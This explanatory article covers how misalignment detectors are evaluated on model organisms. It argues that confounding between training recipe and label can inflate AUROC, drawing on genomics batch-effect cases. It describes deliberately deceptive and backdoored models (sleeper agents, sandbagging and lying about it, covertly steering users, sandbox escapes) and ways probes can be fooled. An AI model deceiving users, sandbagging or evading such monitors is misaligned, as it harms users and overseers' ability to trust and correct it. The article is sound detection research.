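# When misalignment detectors learn how a model was built instead of what it does

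## How misalignment detectors are built and tested

A misalignment detector is a method for telling whether an AI model has aims or habits that its developers did not intend, such as lying to users or sabotaging the work it does for them. Most detectors examine large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. Some read the numbers a model computes while it processes text (its activations), and others read the stored numbers that make up the model (its weights). Researchers look inside models because a capable deceptive model might act exactly like an honest one whenever it is tested, in which case its outputs alone would not reveal the deception.

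### Fine-tuning

A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. Its parameters, or weights, are the billions of numbers that determine those predictions. Pretraining adjusts them using a very large body of text, and fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller, more specific set of examples. Developers use fine-tuning to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, and safety researchers use it to give a model a bad behaviour on purpose.

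In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), each example pairs a prompt with the answer the model should give. According to Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the training objective is the same as in pretraining except that it ignores the prompt's tokens, so the model learns to produce answers but not to predict users' questions. The adjustments are also smaller. For the open model OLMo 2, developers used a peak learning rate (the size of each adjustment) of 0.0003 in pretraining and 0.00001 in SFT.

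Preference training works from comparisons. Each example holds a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one. The best-known method that needs no separate scoring model is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which measures the model against a fixed reference, normally a frozen copy from before this stage of training. Write g(y) for the log-probability that the model in training gives to answer y, minus the log-probability that the reference gives it. The loss for one pair is then

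−log σ( β × [g(chosen) − g(rejected)] )

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β is a constant that governs how far the model may drift from the reference. Training lowers the loss by widening the gap between the two answers. Often both answers become less likely, Lambert writes, and the rejected one simply loses more.

Updating every parameter of a large model takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids this by freezing the original weights and training a small add-on, the adapter. For a weight matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, the adapter might be a pair of thin matrices, B (4,096 × 16) and A (16 × 4,096), and the model then runs with W + BA in place of W. The pair holds about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. In *Large Language Models*, an overview for engineers, Türkoğlu (2026) cites a 65-billion-parameter model that researchers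 fine-tuned in under 48 gigabytes of memory with a compressed variant of LoRA.

As a side effect of this saving, the change to W can have a rank of at most 16, whatever the training examples contain. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in which it acts. Anyone who compares the weights before and after training can therefore detect an adapter without learning anything about the behaviour it produces.

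### Activations and linear probes

Activations are the intermediate numbers that a model computes afresh for each text, unlike its parameters, which stay fixed once training ends. The model first turns every token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the current vectors and adds the result back to them. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. A reading from it at one layer and one token is a single vector, which reflects what the model has computed by that layer about the text up to that token.

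A probe is a simple classifier that takes such a vector as input. A linear probe multiplies each entry by a fixed number and adds up the results, which measures how far the vector points in one chosen direction. Researchers find this direction using labelled examples. In the simplest procedure, they run texts from two classes through the model, store the activation at each text's final token, average the activations within each class, and subtract one average from the other to get the direction. To score a new text, they project its activation at the same layer onto that direction, which gives a single number.

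In 2024, researchers at Anthropic used this procedure for "defection probes", which they tested on sleeper agents. These are models that behave well until the prompt mentions a certain year. The smallest training set had two texts, both asking whether the model is a helpful AI, with the answer "yes" in one and "no" in the other.

Logistic regression is the usual alternative. It finds the weights that best predict the labels and turns the weighted sum of its inputs into a probability. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) use it as their baseline and also train larger probes that read many layers and tokens together. They use 163,016 transcripts labeled for whether the model states something it believes to be false.

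Both procedures find whatever separates the two sets of examples, regardless of what the labels mean. If the lies happened to be longer than the honest answers, either procedure could find a direction for length instead of lying. Hollinsworth and colleagues controlled for length and number of messages to prevent this. They also added answers from other sources to the families of examples where models had written their own lies, so that a probe could not identify lies by who wrote them.

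### Judging an answer or judging a model

The probes above test whether a model is lying in a single text. Other detectors test whether somebody has tampered with the model as a whole. Researchers often treat the two tasks as one field, although they require different evidence.

The distinction is clearest in work on backdoors. A backdoor, or trojan, is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) divides defences into input-level methods, which look for triggers in the incoming text, and model-level methods, which classify a model as clean or backdoored. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction and treat recovering the trigger as a separate task. In one test, they inserted about 24,000 random tokens, one at a time, into about 150 prompts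 and ranked the tokens by how often each set off the bad behaviour.

Model-level methods include weight classifiers and model diffing. A weight classifier classifies a model from its parameters. The US research programme TrojAI has run contests for such classifiers. Model diffing compares a fine-tuned model with the model it came from to see what fine-tuning changed.

Each text is one data point for a probe that works inside a single model, whereas each model is one data point for a weight classifier. A collection of a hundred models therefore gives the classifier a hundred data points, however many parameters each model has. The probe's honest and dishonest texts all pass through the same weights, but the classifier's good and bad models come from separate training runs.

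Some experiments compare two behaviours and two models at once. Hollinsworth and colleagues took two models that both deny having the same hidden goal. One has the goal and is lying, while the other lacks it and is telling the truth. Although the transcripts have the same structure, the largest probe separated the two sets of activations almost perfectly. The probe scored single answers, but every lie came from one model and every honest denial from the other, so the experiment also compares two models. However, the probe was trained on a separate set of transcripts, so it could not have memorised the difference between these two models.

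### AUROC

Most of this work reports results as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a random bad case a higher score than a random good one. A detector that guesses has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1.0.

Suppose a detector gives three bad cases the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four good cases the scores 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The bad case scores higher in eleven of the twelve possible pairs of a bad case and a good one, so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92. The exception is 0.4 against 0.6. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling them all would not change it.

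A detector in use also needs a threshold above which it raises an alarm. In the example, a threshold of 0.65 catches two of the three bad cases with no false alarms. Catching the third means lowering the threshold below 0.4, which also flags one good case in four. AUROC averages over all thresholds, so it can be high even when the detector performs poorly at the one chosen. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in AI agents that use tools, a linear probe for falsification reached an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs when the threshold was set for a 2% false-alarm rate on neutral turns, and 18.9% when it was set for a 1% rate.

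High scores are now common. Hollinsworth and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena, a test in which an agent pursues a hidden side task while it does its official one. But an AUROC depends on the two pools of cases being compared, and the same detector can score very differently when the good pool is replaced with another.

### Model organisms

Testing a detector requires ground truth, meaning cases whose right answer is known independently of the detector. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the field lacks such cases for strategic deception, which is deliberately creating a false belief to achieve something. Hollinsworth and colleagues list real incidents in which AI agents escaped their sandboxes (sealed test environments), broke into companies' systems and tried to mislead people. But these incidents are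 too few and too varied to make a test set, and nobody can be sure what the model "believed" at the time.

Researchers therefore build model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known bad or odd behaviour. In *Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2023), a group at Anthropic argued for starting with models designed to be deceptive, much as biologists study disease in mice bred to have it. They planned to begin with heavy-handed training and gradually reduce it until the failures arose under ordinary conditions. *AuditBench* (2026) lists published organisms that have backdoors, deliberately underperform in capability tests or tamper with their own rewards. Others are harmless by design. For *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues trained one family of models to favour Italian food.

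According to Szablewski and colleagues, the usual method is narrow fine-tuning, which is SFT on chat transcripts that demonstrate a single behaviour or synthetic documents that describe it. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) describe one such process in full in *Did you lie?*. They wrote instructions describing a hidden behaviour, had one AI model generate about 2,000 questions, and mixed in ordinary trivia. They collected the base model's answers under these instructions and had a second AI model tidy them. Then they removed the instructions and fine-tuned the base model on the edited answers. They did this for seven hidden behaviours on two base models and excluded one model organism that would not lie consistently, which left 13. One of the seven behaviours is to do badly on mathematics questions in English, do normally in any other language, and deny this when asked.

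The ground truth about an organism's behaviour is fairly solid, because researchers can measure the behaviour rate, the share of relevant prompts on which the organism shows what it learned. It is harder to establish what an organism believes. Cooney and colleagues point out that a model trained to call the sky green is lying only if it still believes otherwise, and they found little evidence of such beliefs in a survey of seven existing families of organisms. Researchers have studied side effects even less. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) reviewed eleven earlier projects in *How to Train Your Model Organism* and found that all of them reported the behaviour rate, but none fully reported whether the organism could still hold an ordinary conversation.

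An organism thus has both its intended behaviour and the effects of its recipe. The recipe is everything about how a model was made except the behaviour it was meant to learn: the base model, the training method, the source, format and amount of data, the optimiser settings and the random seed.

### What a gene-expression study measures

Genomics has long worked with data of a similar shape. A cell expresses a gene by copying it into RNA, and a gene-expression study measures how much RNA each gene yields in a sample of blood or tissue. Humans have roughly 20,000 protein-coding genes, and a chip or sequencing machine can measure most of them at once. A study therefore produces thousands of numbers for each sample, but often has no more than a few dozen or a few hundred samples. Researchers look for genes whose levels differ between, for example, tumours and healthy tissue, or train a classifier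 to tell the two apart. Because machines can take only a limited number of samples at a time, laboratories process them in groups that share a day, a technician and a bottle of reagent. These shared conditions can shift the readings of many genes together, and geneticists call the resulting differences between groups batch effects.

### One recipe for the bad models, another for the good

Teams also typically build model organisms in sets, using one base model and one training method. The good models they are compared with may have a very different training history. Szablewski and colleagues and Wang and colleagues compare their organisms with the base model, which never went through the organisms' training. Hughes and colleagues, who built roughly 800 backdoored models, instead trained a clean model for each configuration on the same data without the poisoned examples.

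The same problem arises with single answers. In *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), researchers fitted a linear probe to models' activations while the models judged whether a response was deceptive. In one test set, the deceptive label coincided almost exactly with the condition that produced the response, and the researchers warn that a score on that set cannot show whether the probe recognises deception or the condition. They also applied the probe to text as the models generated it. In one model, changing the prompt while keeping the label the same shifted the probe's output as much as changing the label did.

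If every bad model in a collection came from one recipe and every good model from another, a detector could sort them with an AUROC of 0.99 just by recognizing the recipe. The score would not, by itself, show that the detector can recognize misalignment.

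## Confounding between how a model was built and what it does

Confounding occurs when two possible causes of a difference vary together, so we can't tell from the data which one is responsible. In a collection of model organisms, the two causes are a model's label (misaligned or not) and the recipe used to build it.

Suppose a team has 100 models. Fifty are model organisms that hide their instructions from users. The team made them by training LoRA adapters at a high learning rate on chats written by another AI model. The other fifty are honest assistants whose developers updated all the weights, at a lower learning rate, on chats written by people. For each model, the team measures how far its activations point in a certain direction, averaged over a fixed set of harmless prompts. The adapter recipe raises this feature by two standard deviations. The disposition to hide instructions does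 not affect it, but the team does not know that.

### What a detector might read

A detector that separates the two groups could be responding to the behaviour as it occurs, a lasting tendency towards it, the training content that caused it, or incidental features of the training recipe.

Most deception probes aim to detect deception as it occurs. According to *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026), the published successes of these probes all depend on the model lying, so that its output conflicts with what it represents as true. A model that did harm while sincerely believing it was right would show no such conflict. Conversely, a false statement need not be a lie. *Position* (2026), a critique of the evidence in misalignment research, tested existing probes on sarcasm, on personas such as a medieval peasant, and on deceptive lines that the model was only translating. A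 probe that flags these texts is responding to surface features, since nobody in them intends to deceive.

A model can have a disposition without showing the behaviour. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained an adapter that makes a model steer users who ask about renting computer chips towards Bird Labs, a fictional cloud provider, and deny doing so. The model does this only when the system prompt marks the user as an enterprise customer. With free users it acts like the original model, so a probe has no lie to detect, but the disposition is still in the weights. Someone deciding whether to approve a model for release mostly needs to know about the disposition, because the behaviour may never occur during the audit.

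The content of training data affects a model separately from the behavior it teaches. A model fine-tuned on thousands of chats about chip rental may represent that topic more strongly, whether it learned to promote one provider or to compare them all fairly. A detector that responds to the topic would flag the model in either case.

The incidental features are things like the adapter's rank, the learning rate and the style of whichever model wrote the training chats. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of hidden backdoors in AI agents, shows how they can mislead. It compared a backdoored model of 8 billion parameters with a harmless fine-tune and with the base model. On TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, the backdoored model scored lower than the base model, but the harmless fine-tune scored within 0.3 points of the backdoored one, so fine-tuning itself had caused the drop. Without the harmless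 fine-tune, the researchers could not have known whether the backdoor was responsible.

The base model can have an even larger effect. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) ranked every token in a model's vocabulary by how strongly fine-tuning had changed the early layers' response to it. The rankings from two unrelated, clean fine-tunes of the same base model correlated at +0.78. Most of the measured signal therefore came from the shared base model, and Khilar had to subtract that shared part before the method could find any triggers.

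The organisms in the team's collection differ from the honest models in disposition, training content and incidental features, even on harmless prompts, when no organism is hiding anything.

### Overfitting, distribution shift and shortcuts

Confounding is easy to mistake for some better-known problems, and the usual precautions against those problems do not catch it.

A detector overfits when it learns chance features of the models in its training set. If it memorised odd values that a few organisms happened to have in one layer, it would fail on new models, even ones from the same recipes. Researchers guard against this by holding some models back for testing. In the team's collection, a detector that had only learned to recognise adapters would pass that test, because the held-back organisms have adapters too.

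Distribution shift is a difference between the data researchers tested a detector on and the data it is later used on. Confounding can exist within a single dataset, but a distribution shift often reveals it. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and could predict pneumonia reasonably well by combining this with each hospital's pneumonia rate.

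Geirhos and colleagues call this shortcut learning. A shortcut is a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. In their toy example, a network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. It could use shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or location (the training pictures show stars and moons in different corners). The network learned location. All three rules score well on test pictures from the same source as the training pictures, so those tests cannot distinguish them. Enlarging the dataset does not reliably help, because the same regularities tend to recur in large datasets.

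Confounding is a property of the collection, and it makes a shortcut possible without guaranteeing that a detector takes it. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, calls a correlation spurious if it links the label to a feature that is irrelevant to the intended task, and says that a shortcut appears once a model relies on that correlation. A spurious correlation may even be perfect. A detector trained on the team's 100 models might happen to detect the disposition instead, and it could get exactly the same score as one that took the shortcut.

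The survey also distinguishes correlations that exist in the world from those that arise in sampling. Waterbirds live near water, so the background of a photograph helps to identify them in any dataset. If a photographer's signature appeared only on the waterbird pictures in one dataset, it would help to identify waterbirds there but not in other datasets. The link between adapters and hidden instructions is of the second kind. It exists because the team chose to make its bad models with adapters. The decision to build a bad model is a confounder in the strict causal sense, because it determined both what the model would learn and how the team would train it.

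### Why more data cannot separate the two effects

For a single feature x, the situation can be written as

x = a + b × label + c × recipe + noise

The label is 1 for a misaligned model and 0 for an honest one. The recipe is 1 for the adapter recipe and 0 for the ordinary one. The constant a is the average for honest models built with the ordinary recipe, b is the effect of misalignment, and c is the effect of the adapter recipe. The noise has a standard deviation of 1 and covers all other variation between models. In the example, b is 0 and c is 2.

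Four kinds of model are possible, with these averages:

| | Ordinary recipe | Adapter recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | a | a + c |
| Misaligned | a + b | a + b + c |

The team has only honest models from the ordinary recipe and misaligned models from the adapter recipe. Subtracting the honest models' average from the misaligned models' average gives b + c = 2. The true values fit this result, but so do b = 5 and c = −3, and so do b = 2 and c = 0, which would make the feature an excellent sign of misalignment.

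A larger sample of the same kind would not separate b from c. In the team's data the label equals the recipe for every model, so the equation reduces to x = a + (b + c) × label + noise. Any two pairs of values for b and c with the same sum predict the same data, so no calculation on the data can favour one pair over the other. Going from 50 to 5,000 models in each group cuts the standard error of the difference from 0.2 to 0.02, but the team then has a more precise estimate of b + c and still knows nothing about b. Extra prompts don't help, because every new reading has the same label and recipe as the model it came from. A more flexible classifier doesn't help either, because it receives the same column of zeros and ones whether the team calls that column "misaligned" or "adapter".

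Statisticians call b + c estimable and b alone non-estimable. *A guide to creating design matrices for gene expression experiments* gives an example with twelve mice. A laboratory processes groups A and B in one batch and groups C and D in another, and an analyst asks for four group effects and a batch effect. One of the five columns in the table of explanatory variables is a combination of the others, so the data can determine only four quantities, and the software returns a blank for one of the effects. Dropping the batch column removes the blank, but the comparison of A with C still contains the batch difference. Only comparisons within a batch, such as A with B, are free of it.

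Training a detector produces no such blank. The training procedure simply returns a classifier with a good score.

*Meffil* shows how much confounding can distort a comparison. It compared DNA methylation, the chemical marks on DNA that help to regulate genes, in blood from umbilical cords and blood from adolescents. When both kinds of sample had been randomised across batches, it found 14 differences. When the cord samples came from one project and the adolescent samples from another, it found 38,950, which included only seven of the 14. The paper concluded that the vast majority of the 38,950 were false positives.

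The same ambiguity affects probes that judge single answers. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, set up a game in which a language model knows a secret bit (0 or 1) and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. In conversations with allies, the true bit always equals the answer the game calls for, so a probe trained only on those conversations can be described as a probe for either one. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. In conversations with rivals, the two are always opposite, so the probe's AUROC for one is exactly 1 minus its AUROC for the other.

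In a model that Jayabahu had trained by reward to lie to every rival, the ally-trained probe scored 0.006 for the true bit in the final layer. The activations still contained the true bit, since a probe trained on both ally and rival conversations scored 1.000 on them. The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, and Jayabahu does not attribute the whole gain to separating the labels. In another model, two probes were both perfect on fresh ally conversations, so a researcher could not have used those conversations to choose between them, but they scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival conversations.

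The team can separate the two effects by filling one of the empty cells. If it trains honest models by the adapter recipe, as matched controls, their average is a + c, and subtracting it from the organisms' average leaves b. This difference is the effect of misalignment under the adapter recipe. It is also the effect under other recipes if the effects of misalignment and recipe add up, as the equation assumes. When confounding is complete, statistical correction cannot replace the missing models, because it uses only the same data.

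Real recipes also have several parts. The team's organisms differ from its honest models in training method, learning rate and source of chats, and each of these could have its own constant. *Benchmarking batch-effect correction in clinical bead-based multiplex immunoassays* reports a similar problem in a blood-test study, where the day, reagent lot and operator had partly or completely changed together from batch to batch, so the researchers could not work out afterwards how much each had contributed. The team might likewise learn that the recipe matters without learning which part of it does.

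### How high a useless feature can score

Austin and Steyerberg (2012), in *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model*, derive the AUROC of a feature that follows a normal distribution with the same spread in both groups. It is

AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where d is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The √2 is there because AUROC compares two randomly chosen models, and the difference between two independent readings varies √2 times as much as one reading does.

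The team's feature has d = 2, so its AUROC is Φ(1.41), or about 0.92. It would look like a very good detector of hidden instructions. The formula does not depend on the proportion of bad models, so collecting ten times as many honest models from the ordinary recipe would leave the score at 0.92.

Now suppose that the team mixes its recipes, so that 80% of the organisms and 20% of the honest models have adapters. Draw one organism and one honest model at random. In 64% of such pairs only the organism has an adapter, and it scores higher 92% of the time. In 32% of pairs both models come from the same recipe, and the result is a coin toss. In the remaining 4% only the honest model has an adapter, and the organism scores higher just 8% of the time. Together these give

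0.64 × 0.92 + 0.32 × 0.50 + 0.04 × 0.08 ≈ 0.75

In general, the AUROC of this feature is 0.5 plus 0.42 times the difference between the two shares.

| Organisms with adapters | Honest models with adapters | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.92 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.75 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.50 |
| 20% | 80% | 0.25 |

Every row uses the same feature, which is unrelated to misalignment, and only the composition of the collection changes. The 0.75 is perhaps the most misleading result, because it looks like a modest but real signal, and a team that had used both recipes in both groups might think it had dealt with the confounding.

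Confounding can also hide a real signal. If misalignment raised a feature by two standard deviations and the adapter recipe lowered it by two, the organisms and honest models in the original collection would have the same average, and the AUROC would be 0.50.

Detectors normally combine many features, which makes the problem worse because small effects of the recipe on each feature can add up to a nearly perfect detector. If the recipe shifts 100 independent features by only 0.4 standard deviations each, any one of them has an AUROC of about 0.61, but their sum separates the groups by four standard deviations and has an AUROC of about 0.998.

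Soneson, Gerster and Delorenzi (2014), in *Batch Effect Confounding Leads to Strong Bias in Performance Estimates*, ran the equivalent experiment with simulated gene-expression data. They randomly assigned samples to two groups with no real difference, added a batch effect, and varied how closely batch and group coincided. Then they trained standard classifiers and estimated their accuracy by cross-validation, in which each part of the data serves in turn as the test set. The estimates were roughly correct only when batch and group were unrelated. At every other level of confounding, the classifiers appeared to predict which group a sample belonged to, even though the groups did not differ.

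### From separating organisms to detecting misalignment

A claim that a detector works on misaligned models usually rests on an inference with these steps:

1. The detector scores organisms higher than controls.
2. It does so on models outside its training set, and on enough of them to rule out luck.
3. Therefore organisms and controls differ systematically in something the detector measures.
4. Misalignment is the only systematic difference between them.
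5. Therefore the detector responds to misalignment.
6. It responds in the same way to misalignment that nobody put there on purpose.
7. Therefore it detects misalignment in models generally.

Step 4 is the premise that fails. The evidence for the first three steps can be excellent, as it is in the example, but it shows only that the detector can distinguish two ways of making a model. A better score would not repair the argument, because we would expect a high score under either explanation. The detector may still be useful, but the experiment gave no reason to prefer one explanation over the other.

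Step 6 is doubtful for a different reason. Model organisms may be poor stand-ins for models that become misaligned by accident, and the detector would then suffer from distribution shift even if researchers had matched their controls perfectly. But there is little point in asking whether the detector's response to misalignment carries over to new models before establishing that it responds to misalignment at all.

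The weakness of step 4 shows up when clean models vary. One version of Khilar's statistic flagged two of six clean models because their recipe differed from the reference models'. After Khilar rescaled each model's weight changes to a typical size, the statistic flagged no clean models and still found every backdoor. A false-alarm rate measured on clean models from a single recipe would not have revealed the fault.

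### Essential and incidental parts of a recipe

Step 4 would be true if the controls matched the organisms in everything but misalignment. This is feasible for most of a recipe. The adapter's rank, the optimiser, the format of the chats and the model that wrote them are incidental factors, because the team could change them and still get models that hide their instructions. For example, the team could toss a coin for each planned model to decide whether to use an adapter, so that on average the organisms and the honest models would have adapters equally often.

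The training content that instils the behaviour is an essential factor, and assigning it by coin toss does not separate it from the label. Suppose the team tosses a coin to decide which models train on chats where the assistant hides its instructions. Because the chats produce the behaviour, the models that get them become the organisms and the others stay honest. To separate the two factors, the team would need honest models that had trained on the same chats and misaligned models that had not.

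Models of the first sort sometimes arise by accident when training fails, as with the organism that Cooney and colleagues excluded because it would not lie consistently. But a failed organism may be unusual in other ways, and there are rarely many of them. Misaligned models that never saw the obvious content are easier to make. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) included one model fine-tuned only on sequences of numbers produced by a misaligned model. The training data contained no sign of the intended behaviour, so a detector that looks for suspicious subject matter would find nothing there. If a detector flags both such a model and one trained on explicit examples, it is less likely to be relying on the content.

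The content of training examples also has features that are incidental to the behaviour being trained. Szablewski and colleagues trained two sets of models to bring up submarines in conversations about the military, one on examples adapted from outside sources and the other on fully synthetic examples. The behaviour, its rate and the training methods were the same, but interpretability tools recovered the behaviour less well from the models trained on synthetic data. The source of the examples had affected the models in a way that the behaviour did not require. A team can therefore vary the source, wording and length of its examples, and train its control models on harmless examples about the same topic, even though it cannot give them the behaviour itself.

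Whether a feature is essential or incidental depends partly on the question. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* notes that the background of a bird photograph is irrelevant to classifying birds by anatomy but relevant to classifying them by habitat. Similarly, a trace of forbidden material may be fair evidence if the question is only whether a customer fine-tuned a model on that material, but it is at best indirect evidence of whether the model will deceive its users.

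Some incidental factors also affect behaviour. A very low learning rate may leave the organism barely changed, and a high one may make it misbehave more often. If a team assigned learning rates at random and changed nothing else, its organisms would differ in how badly they behaved as well as in how they were made. Szablewski and colleagues therefore adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data for each training method until the behaviour rates were close, which meant they could not also match the settings exactly.

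## Batch effects in genomics and the false findings they produced

Batch effects can produce this kind of confounding in genomics. *Removing Batch Effects in Analysis of Expression Microarray Data* (Chen, Grennan and colleagues, 2011) defines a batch as the samples that one site processes over a short period on the same platform (the same type of chip or machine). A batch effect is the combined error from differences in time and place between batches.

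### Sources of batch effects

In 2011 most chip platforms could take fewer than 24 samples at a time, according to Chen and colleagues, while a population study might need hundreds or thousands. *Randomization in Laboratory Procedure Is Key to Obtaining Reproducible Microarray Results*, a comparison of several research centres, mentions a washing station that holds four samples. One of the centres worked within such limits by running two groups of samples on one day and two other groups on another. Comparing a group from the first day with a group from the second therefore also meant comparing the two days.

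The usual sources of batch effects include the processing date, the technician, the reagent lot, the platform and the site. The ozone level in the air can also change a chip's readings. The date matters only as a proxy for temperature, ozone, reagent age and other conditions that laboratories rarely record, and these may differ between samples processed on the same date.

Analysts routinely normalise their data by rescaling each sample so that its distribution of readings matches the others. This removes differences in overall brightness between chips, but it leaves batch effects that raise the readings for some genes and lower them for others. In a study of bladder cancer, the healthy control samples still clustered perfectly by processing date after normalisation.

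### How common batch effects are

In 2010 a group of statisticians and computational biologists reanalyzed nine public datasets, including the bladder cancer study, to look for batch effects. They used the processing date or group as a marker of batch and tested every feature (such as a gene's expression level or the strength of a protein signal) for an association with it. All nine datasets had batch effects, and the share of features associated with batch ranged from 32.1% to 99.5%.

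For six of the datasets they could also measure how closely batch coincided with the outcome under study, on a scale from 0% (unrelated) to 100% (completely confounded).

| Dataset | Confounding of batch with outcome | Features associated with batch | Features associated with outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bladder cancer, gene expression | 29.7% | 50.5% | 71.9% |
| Human populations, gene expression | 77.6% | 73.7% | 62.2% |
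| Ovarian cancer, blood proteins | 100% | 51.7% | 51.7% |
| Human populations, DNA copy number | 29.2% | 99.5% | 98.8% |
| Bipolar disorder, DNA copy number | 12.2% | 83.8% | 74.1% |
| 1000 Genomes Project, DNA sequencing | 24.2% | 32.1% | 16.9% |

The two figures for ovarian cancer are identical because both tests compared the same two groups. Every cancer sample was in one batch and every control was in another, so dividing the samples by disease was the same as dividing them by batch.

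The group also computed principal components, the patterns that account for most of the variation in a dataset. In general, the largest patterns followed batch more closely than biology. In the sequencing data, 32% of features were associated with the date, but up to 73% were associated with the second-largest pattern. Biology could not explain that pattern, because only 17% of features were associated with the outcome. Some unrecorded condition was probably affecting the measurements too.

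Chen and colleagues found something similar in brain tissue from 62 people. Three laboratories each measured samples from all 62, in 23 batches altogether. Batch effects accounted for almost half of the variation in the main patterns, with 42% due to the laboratory and 7% to the date. After batch effects, the largest source was the time between death and tissue collection, at 9%, and the donors' psychiatric diagnoses accounted for less.

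Chen and colleagues cite a survey of 219 papers from the first half of 2010 that used chip data from more than 30 samples. Fewer than 10% of the papers addressed batch effects. Some researchers had believed they could avoid batch effects entirely by using one technician, one laboratory and one platform.

A batch effect unrelated to the outcome mostly adds noise and hides real differences. In the four cases below, the batch and the outcome varied together, which is more dangerous.

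### Gene expression in European and Asian populations

In *Common genetic variants account for differences in gene expression among ethnic groups*, Spielman and colleagues (2007) compared cell lines from people of European ancestry with cell lines from Chinese and Japanese people. About 26% of the 4,197 genes they tested differed in expression between the two groups at a significance threshold of roughly one in 100,000 per gene, strict enough to keep the chance of even one false positive in the whole set near 5%. For the genes most clearly controlled by nearby DNA variants, they attributed the differences in expression largely to differences in how common those variants were in each population.

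Akey, Biswas and colleagues (2007), in *On the design and analysis of gene expression studies in human populations*, reanalysed the data from Spielman and colleagues with a less conservative method and estimated that at least 78% of genes differed. A strict threshold counts only the genes that are individually convincing, whereas their method used the whole distribution of p-values to estimate the total. If a gene does not differ, its p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. So if 11% of all genes have p-values above 0.5, about twice that share, 22%, are probably unaffected, and the other 78% differ.

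That seemed far too high, because the same researchers had recently estimated that about 17% of genes differ between people of European and African ancestry. Their own study was smaller, so they repeatedly drew eight people from each of Spielman's groups to check whether sample size could explain the gap. The average estimate fell only to 43%.

They then downloaded the raw files, each of which has its creation date in the header. Spielman and colleagues had run most of the European samples in 2003 and 2004 and all the Asian samples in 2005 and 2006. Akey and colleagues ran three further tests using these dates:

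- Comparing samples by year of processing instead of ancestry, they estimated that at least 94% of genes differed.
- Comparing only the European samples with one another, by year, they estimated that 79% differed. Ancestry could not be the reason here, and yet the figure was as high as the original one for ancestry.
- Comparing the populations after adjusting for year, they found no evidence that any gene differed.

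Year and ancestry coincided almost completely, so adjusting for the year also removed whatever effect ancestry had. The last result therefore does not show that the populations are the same. Akey and colleagues accepted this and concluded only that these data did not justify attributing the differences to biology. They added that the same objection applied to the genetic explanation, since any variant more common in one batch would appear to be linked to the genes whose measured expression the batch had shifted.

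In their reply, Spielman and Cheung conceded the main point, acknowledging that the team had not randomised the growing and processing of the cell lines by population, although the original paper said it had. The laboratory had processed other European cell lines alongside the Asian ones, but not the European lines in the comparison, except those from four people whose samples fell outside the 2003–2004 period. They still defended the finding, partly by arguing that another group's published study had confirmed it.

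Later work suggests that the populations do differ in gene expression, though the size of the difference is unclear. Price, Patterson and colleagues (2008), whose team included Spielman and Cheung, took a better approach in *Effects of cis and trans Genetic Ancestry on Gene Expression*. They studied African Americans, whose share of European ancestry varies, so they could look for the effect of ancestry within one population. According to *Transcriptome variation in human populations and its potential application in forensics*, a later sequencing study of 20 European and Chinese cell lines found just over 400 genes that differed, mostly by modest amounts. *Transcriptome Sequencing from Diverse Human Populations Reveals Differentiated Regulatory Architecture* attributed about 25% of the variation in expression among 45 people to differences between their seven populations, but found few genes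 that differed systematically.

The dataset from Spielman and colleagues also contained pairs of genes that rose and fell together in the samples from one year but moved in opposite directions in the samples from another. When the 2010 group shuffled the year labels at random, such reversals became much rarer. This matters for any detector that combines features, because a classifier that relied on the relation between two genes could have learned a rule that held in one batch and failed in the next, even if neither gene's average had changed.

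### A blood test for ovarian cancer

Doctors usually find ovarian cancer late, when about 35% of patients survive for five years, compared with more than 90% of patients whose cancer is still confined to the ovary (stage I). Petricoin, Ardekani and colleagues (2002) looked for an early sign of the disease in blood serum. Their mass spectrometer separated proteins by their mass-to-charge ratio and recorded a signal at about 15,000 points along that scale. A search program tried small sets of points until it found a set of five whose signals completely distinguished 50 patients from 50 unaffected women.

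They then tested the pattern on 116 new samples, with the diagnoses hidden from the operators. It identified all 50 cancers, including 18 at stage I, and correctly cleared 63 of the 66 women without cancer. According to the paper, the laboratory had intermingled patients and controls on the same chips. Using new samples also protected against overfitting. But hiding the diagnoses from the operators could not help if the two groups' samples had already been handled differently. The test samples also came from the same experiment as the training samples.

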